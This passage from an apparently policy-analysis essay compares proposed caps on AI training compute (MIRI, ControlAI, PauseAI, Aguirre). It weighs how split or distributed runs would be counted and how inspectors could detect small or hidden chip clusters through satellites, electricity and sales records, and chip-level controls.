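A company could also leave the three models separate and have them answer questions together. Erben and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum would count each model separately. Aguirre also counts the compute behind each answer, which would total more than 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP for an answer that drew on three independently trained models. But in his appendixes he applies the 10^27 cap only to training compute, so the combined system would not exceed it. In the main essay he calls for a limit on the compute behind any output, which could rule the system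 out.

### Training spread across distant sites

Splitting a training run between sites doesn't change its total compute. If four data centres each perform 3 × 10^26 FLOP of the same run, the total is 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP by any of these methods. Location matters for rules that apply to clusters, because four sites might each be below a limit that they would exceed together.

Large companies already train models across multiple sites. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, in several data centres connected by its own network. In *Pooling Europe's compute*, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) present distributed training as a way for Europe to develop frontier AI. They want EU governments to clarify how data-protection and sovereignty rules apply when training data crosses borders.

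Slow connections are a greater obstacle, because in ordinary training chips share their updates after every step, which requires a very fast network. The DeepMind research that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite reduced the necessary bandwidth about a hundredfold, and smaller developers have used related methods to train useful models over the public internet.

In November 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect completed INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters and learned from a trillion tokens. The company used up to 14 servers with eight H100s each, on three continents. Communication took up about 17% of the time when the servers were spread around the world, and about 4% when all of them were in the United States. By the usual formula, the run took:

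6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP

INTELLECT-1's training run used about a seventeenth of the computation allowed under MIRI's cap and less than a ten-thousandth of that allowed under ControlAI's and Aguirre's. It shows that a run large enough to need approval under MIRI's treaty is practical over ordinary internet connections. It doesn't show that a run near 10^27 FLOP, which would take thousands of times as much computation, could be done this way.

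Each of Prime Intellect's servers would be below MIRI's limit of 16 H100s if inspectors counted each building separately. Under the shared-task test, all 112 chips count as one cluster, which the owners would have to register. Aguirre's chip controls apply only to clusters with high-speed connections, so they might not cover a group of sites on slow links, whatever its size, but his cap on the model's total compute would still apply. *Keep the Future Human* suggests that chips could produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and compute behind a model, which would let an inspector add up the compute from every site.

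Under MIRI's treaty, each government reports the runs in its own jurisdiction. If four countries each hosted a quarter of a run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP, each part would be below the approval threshold but the whole run would be above it. The treaty's definition of a run has no geographical limit, so governments should count the whole, but the treaty does not specify which of them would report it. The Commission's guidelines offer one possible answer. If a consortium has several organisations develop a model for it and then releases the model, the consortium's coordinator is usually responsible for notifying the Commission.

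## How small a cluster can be policed

Counting rules apply only to training that inspectors know about, and a developer who means to break a cap won't report the run, so inspectors would have to find the chips. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, estimated that inspectors would probably miss clusters smaller than about 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owner isn't hiding the chips, and possibly clusters up to ten times that size if the owner is. MIRI, ControlAI and Aguirre all propose that supervision start at far smaller clusters.

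### Three tasks for inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks. Inspectors have to stop people from using monitored chips for banned training, follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, and find existing chips that nobody has declared.

They expect monitoring to keep working at low thresholds, because inspectors watch each chip separately and can cut the power to a building if they can't tell what its chips are doing. Adding sites raises the total cost of monitoring but doesn't make any one site harder to watch. They also expect tracking of new chips to keep working, because so few companies can make them. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them, and three firms make the fast memory. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

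Undeclared chips get harder to find as the threshold falls, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and there are many more of those to check. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect this task to fail first.

Koopmanschap and Barten may be too confident about monitoring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a RAND model in which a developer disguises the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, as 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's treaty starts to require approval. A low threshold can therefore make it harder to supervise known chips too. Koopmanschap and Barten also do not explain how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Inspectors can rely on cutting the power only if the government that controls the building lets them.

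### What a site looks like from outside

The estimate of 10,000 H100-equivalents depends mostly on cooling. That many chips draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers to remove the heat, but they fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A small building with a row of towers therefore stands out in a satellite image.

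Smaller clusters need less distinctive equipment. The table lists Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence alongside the threshold at which supervision of a cluster starts under each plan. PauseAI's plan has no such threshold.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Sites with similar cooling or power use | Supervision starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | cooling towers or large chillers | cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills | – |
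| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | air-cooled chillers | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Aguirre |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | ordinary air-conditioning units | millions of mid-size businesses | ControlAI |
| 16 | 16 kilowatts | not assessed | not assessed | MIRI |

A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

The most direct evidence comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are weak evidence for a limit. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 figure rests on this one analysis. It shows that detection is possible at that scale, but not that smaller sites are undetectable, and intelligence agencies may be able to find them. The paper gives no rate of false alarms, which would matter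 to anyone searching a whole country.

Inspectors can also use electricity records to look for data centres. Researchers estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. The records don't show what the electricity is for, so Scher and colleagues suggest visiting aluminium smelters to check that they haven't been converted into data centres. Unlike satellite surveillance, checking the records also requires the utility's cooperation.

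Satellites detect cooling equipment, so the smallest cluster they can find depends on how much power it uses. As chips do more arithmetic per watt, a 10-megawatt site will hold more H100-equivalents, and satellites will miss increasingly powerful clusters.

### Deliberately hidden sites

An owner trying to hide a cluster could generate electricity on site and keep the training network off the internet. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors couldn't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They call this part of their analysis especially uncertain. Their estimates cover only specialised AI chips, not consumer graphics cards.

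Ownership data put a rough ceiling on how many AI chips anyone could be hiding. Using public sources, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributed the other 4.5 million to China (about 1.1 million) and a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners (3.4 million). Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could still be very large under that ceiling, since a million chips is roughly the scale of the largest known data centre.

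At least 12.7 million chips have a known owner but no identified location. Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, has identified the buildings that house about 3 million chips, or 15% of the total. A government could require the owners to disclose the other locations.

### What a hidden cluster could train

How much a hidden cluster matters depends on the cap. The table shows how long such a cluster would take to reach the training compute at which each plan's ban starts, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation.

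| H100s in the hidden cluster | 10^24 FLOP (MIRI) | 10^25 FLOP (PauseAI) | 10^27 FLOP (ControlAI and Aguirre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | 292 days | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 292 days | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 292 days |

A developer would need about 80,000 H100s in one place to break the 10^27 cap within a year. Satellite imagery would probably reveal a site that large unless the owner had hidden it well. In the same time, a developer could break PauseAI's cap with only about 800 H100s and MIRI's with about 80.

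Ten thousand H100s running for a year perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so a cap near 10^26 is roughly the lowest that satellites alone could enforce. Even that limit assumes that the owner isn't hiding the site and developers don't link several small sites.

Better algorithms would make the higher caps harder to police as well. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP to train with today's methods. If that amount fell tenfold a year, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could train the model in a year-long run within 11 months from now. If it fell threefold a year, the same cluster could do so after about 23 months. The authority would have to lower the cap to match and then find clusters that satellites tend to miss.

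ControlAI would ban clusters above 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 10,100 H100s. That threshold is almost exactly at the detection limit, so inspectors could check much of the rule from outside. They would need other evidence to enforce ControlAI's licensing requirement, which starts at a hundredth of that speed.

### Sales records and informants

Supervision would start at about 1/10 of the satellite limit under Aguirre's plan, 1/100 under ControlAI's and 1/625 under MIRI's. These levels may still be enforceable, because inspectors can start with paperwork. The law would require owners to declare their clusters, and governments could compare those declarations with sales records from chipmakers and server companies. Epoch AI traced most chips without any legal power to demand records. A 16-chip cluster costs about $500,000, and a legitimate purchase of that size leaves records.

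Scher and colleagues rate each detection method by cluster size and by whether a government is searching its own territory or checking on another country. At 16 chips, they expect a government searching at home to get the most from compulsory reporting, undercover sales, black-market monitoring, and payments to owners who move their chips to a monitored site. Sales records and whistleblowers would help less at home but would be very useful for checking on another government. They don't rely on satellites in either case for clusters of 100 chips or fewer.

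Paper trails and informants can also miss small clusters. A small site employs few people, so few could report it. Smugglers avoid ordinary sales records, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for 6,250 clusters of 16 chips.

Hidden chips should become a smaller problem if governments track all new ones, because the hidden stock would stop growing and, according to Scher and colleagues, AI chips typically last only a few years. But they warn that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the world's total. Growth in monitored data centres would not make a secret project any safer if it had enough chips to train a dangerous model.

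Some plans lack methods they would need. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, ControlAI would look for hidden sites using satellites, aircraft and electricity records, all of which work poorly at its 100-chip threshold. They found no whistleblower protections or tracking of chip production in its plan. They found that Aguirre's plan includes production tracking and a chip registry, but no method of finding hidden sites.

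### Why MIRI kept the limit at 16

In the notes to MIRI's treaty, Scher and colleagues say clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find, and describe the 16-chip limit as "likely to be challenging".

They chose it anyway because, on their assumptions, 16 chips would take about two years to reach the banned amount of training. They didn't go lower partly because smaller clusters would be even harder to find. The limit is useful even if some clusters go undetected. If inspectors find 50 undeclared chips in a warehouse, the owner has broken the rule, and nobody has to prove what the chips were training.

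Scher and colleagues also suggest a staged alternative. Countries would declare and centralise clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30, then move on to smaller ones. This would give intelligence services time to improve their methods before the hardest searches began. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is a precedent, since it left out underground tests, which were difficult to detect.

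The delay would give states longer to hide their chips, and owners could use the time to train models. Under the two-year timetable in the treaty's appendix, the owner of 99 H100s could complete six banned training runs before the deadline, since each would take 118 days on MIRI's assumptions.

### Controls built into chips

Chips that enforced a limit themselves would reduce the need to search buildings. Aguirre relies heavily on this idea. *Keep the Future Human* says the relevant chips "already contain the hardware capabilities needed for a first version" of his plan, and cites reports from the American research organisations RAND and the Center for a New American Security.

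According to Ansari, an H100 already has counters that record the operations it performs, secret keys fixed at manufacture, and a start-up process that accepts only signed firmware. But Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and owners can access them through the firmware. Ansari considers a meter built on these counters the least resistant to cheating of three proposed designs.

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale: deployable now, near-term, needing research and development, and speculative. Four of the mechanisms closely match functions that Aguirre wants.

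| Function Aguirre wants | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Confirm a chip's location | near-term in software; needs research to resist tampering |
| Connect only to approved chips | speculative on the chip; near-term with outside equipment |
| Stop when a compute allowance runs out | needs research |
| Prove how a developer trained a model | needs research |

Aguirre's first version is therefore plausible for companies that cooperate, but not as a check on governments. Ansari quotes RAND's warning that the H100's existing protections don't defend against physical attack. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges" and notes that a flaw could force governments to replace millions of chips. IFP, an American think tank, supports the technology, but its *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* acknowledges that today's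 AI systems offer no trustworthy way to verify their use while protecting privacy.

Firmware updates would be quicker to introduce, but Scher and colleagues point out that owners could decline to install them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that licences added to current chips this way are very unlikely to withstand a state's attempts to defeat them. Security cameras might make up for this weakness, but inspectors can install them only at sites they have already found.

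The new chip designs that Aguirre wants for lasting security are years away. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, then another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. On that estimate, if work started now, enough chips would be in use between 2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about existing chips, which they think engineers could retrofit within one or two years of finishing the design, provided that governments already knew where the chips were. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that a developer might still get around a limit on each chip by splitting the work.

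Location checks are closer to use. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes them as a key proposal for enforcing American export controls. A server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Because the reply can't travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

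The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking would work. In March 2026 its American trade association called the tracking rules in a proposed Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

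Timed replies are better suited to enforcing export controls than to enforcing a limit on small clusters. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so one millisecond of unexplained round-trip delay leaves a chip's distance uncertain by about 150 kilometres. That may be precise enough to show that a chip has left the country, but not that 17 chips are in the same room.

Small clusters also weaken the argument that chip controls don't have to be perfect. Ansari reasons that even a government with a specialised laboratory would find it impractical to open up and alter thousands of chips one at a time. It could much more easily alter 16, or perhaps 100, so the protection is weakest for small clusters, which inspectors are also least likely to find.
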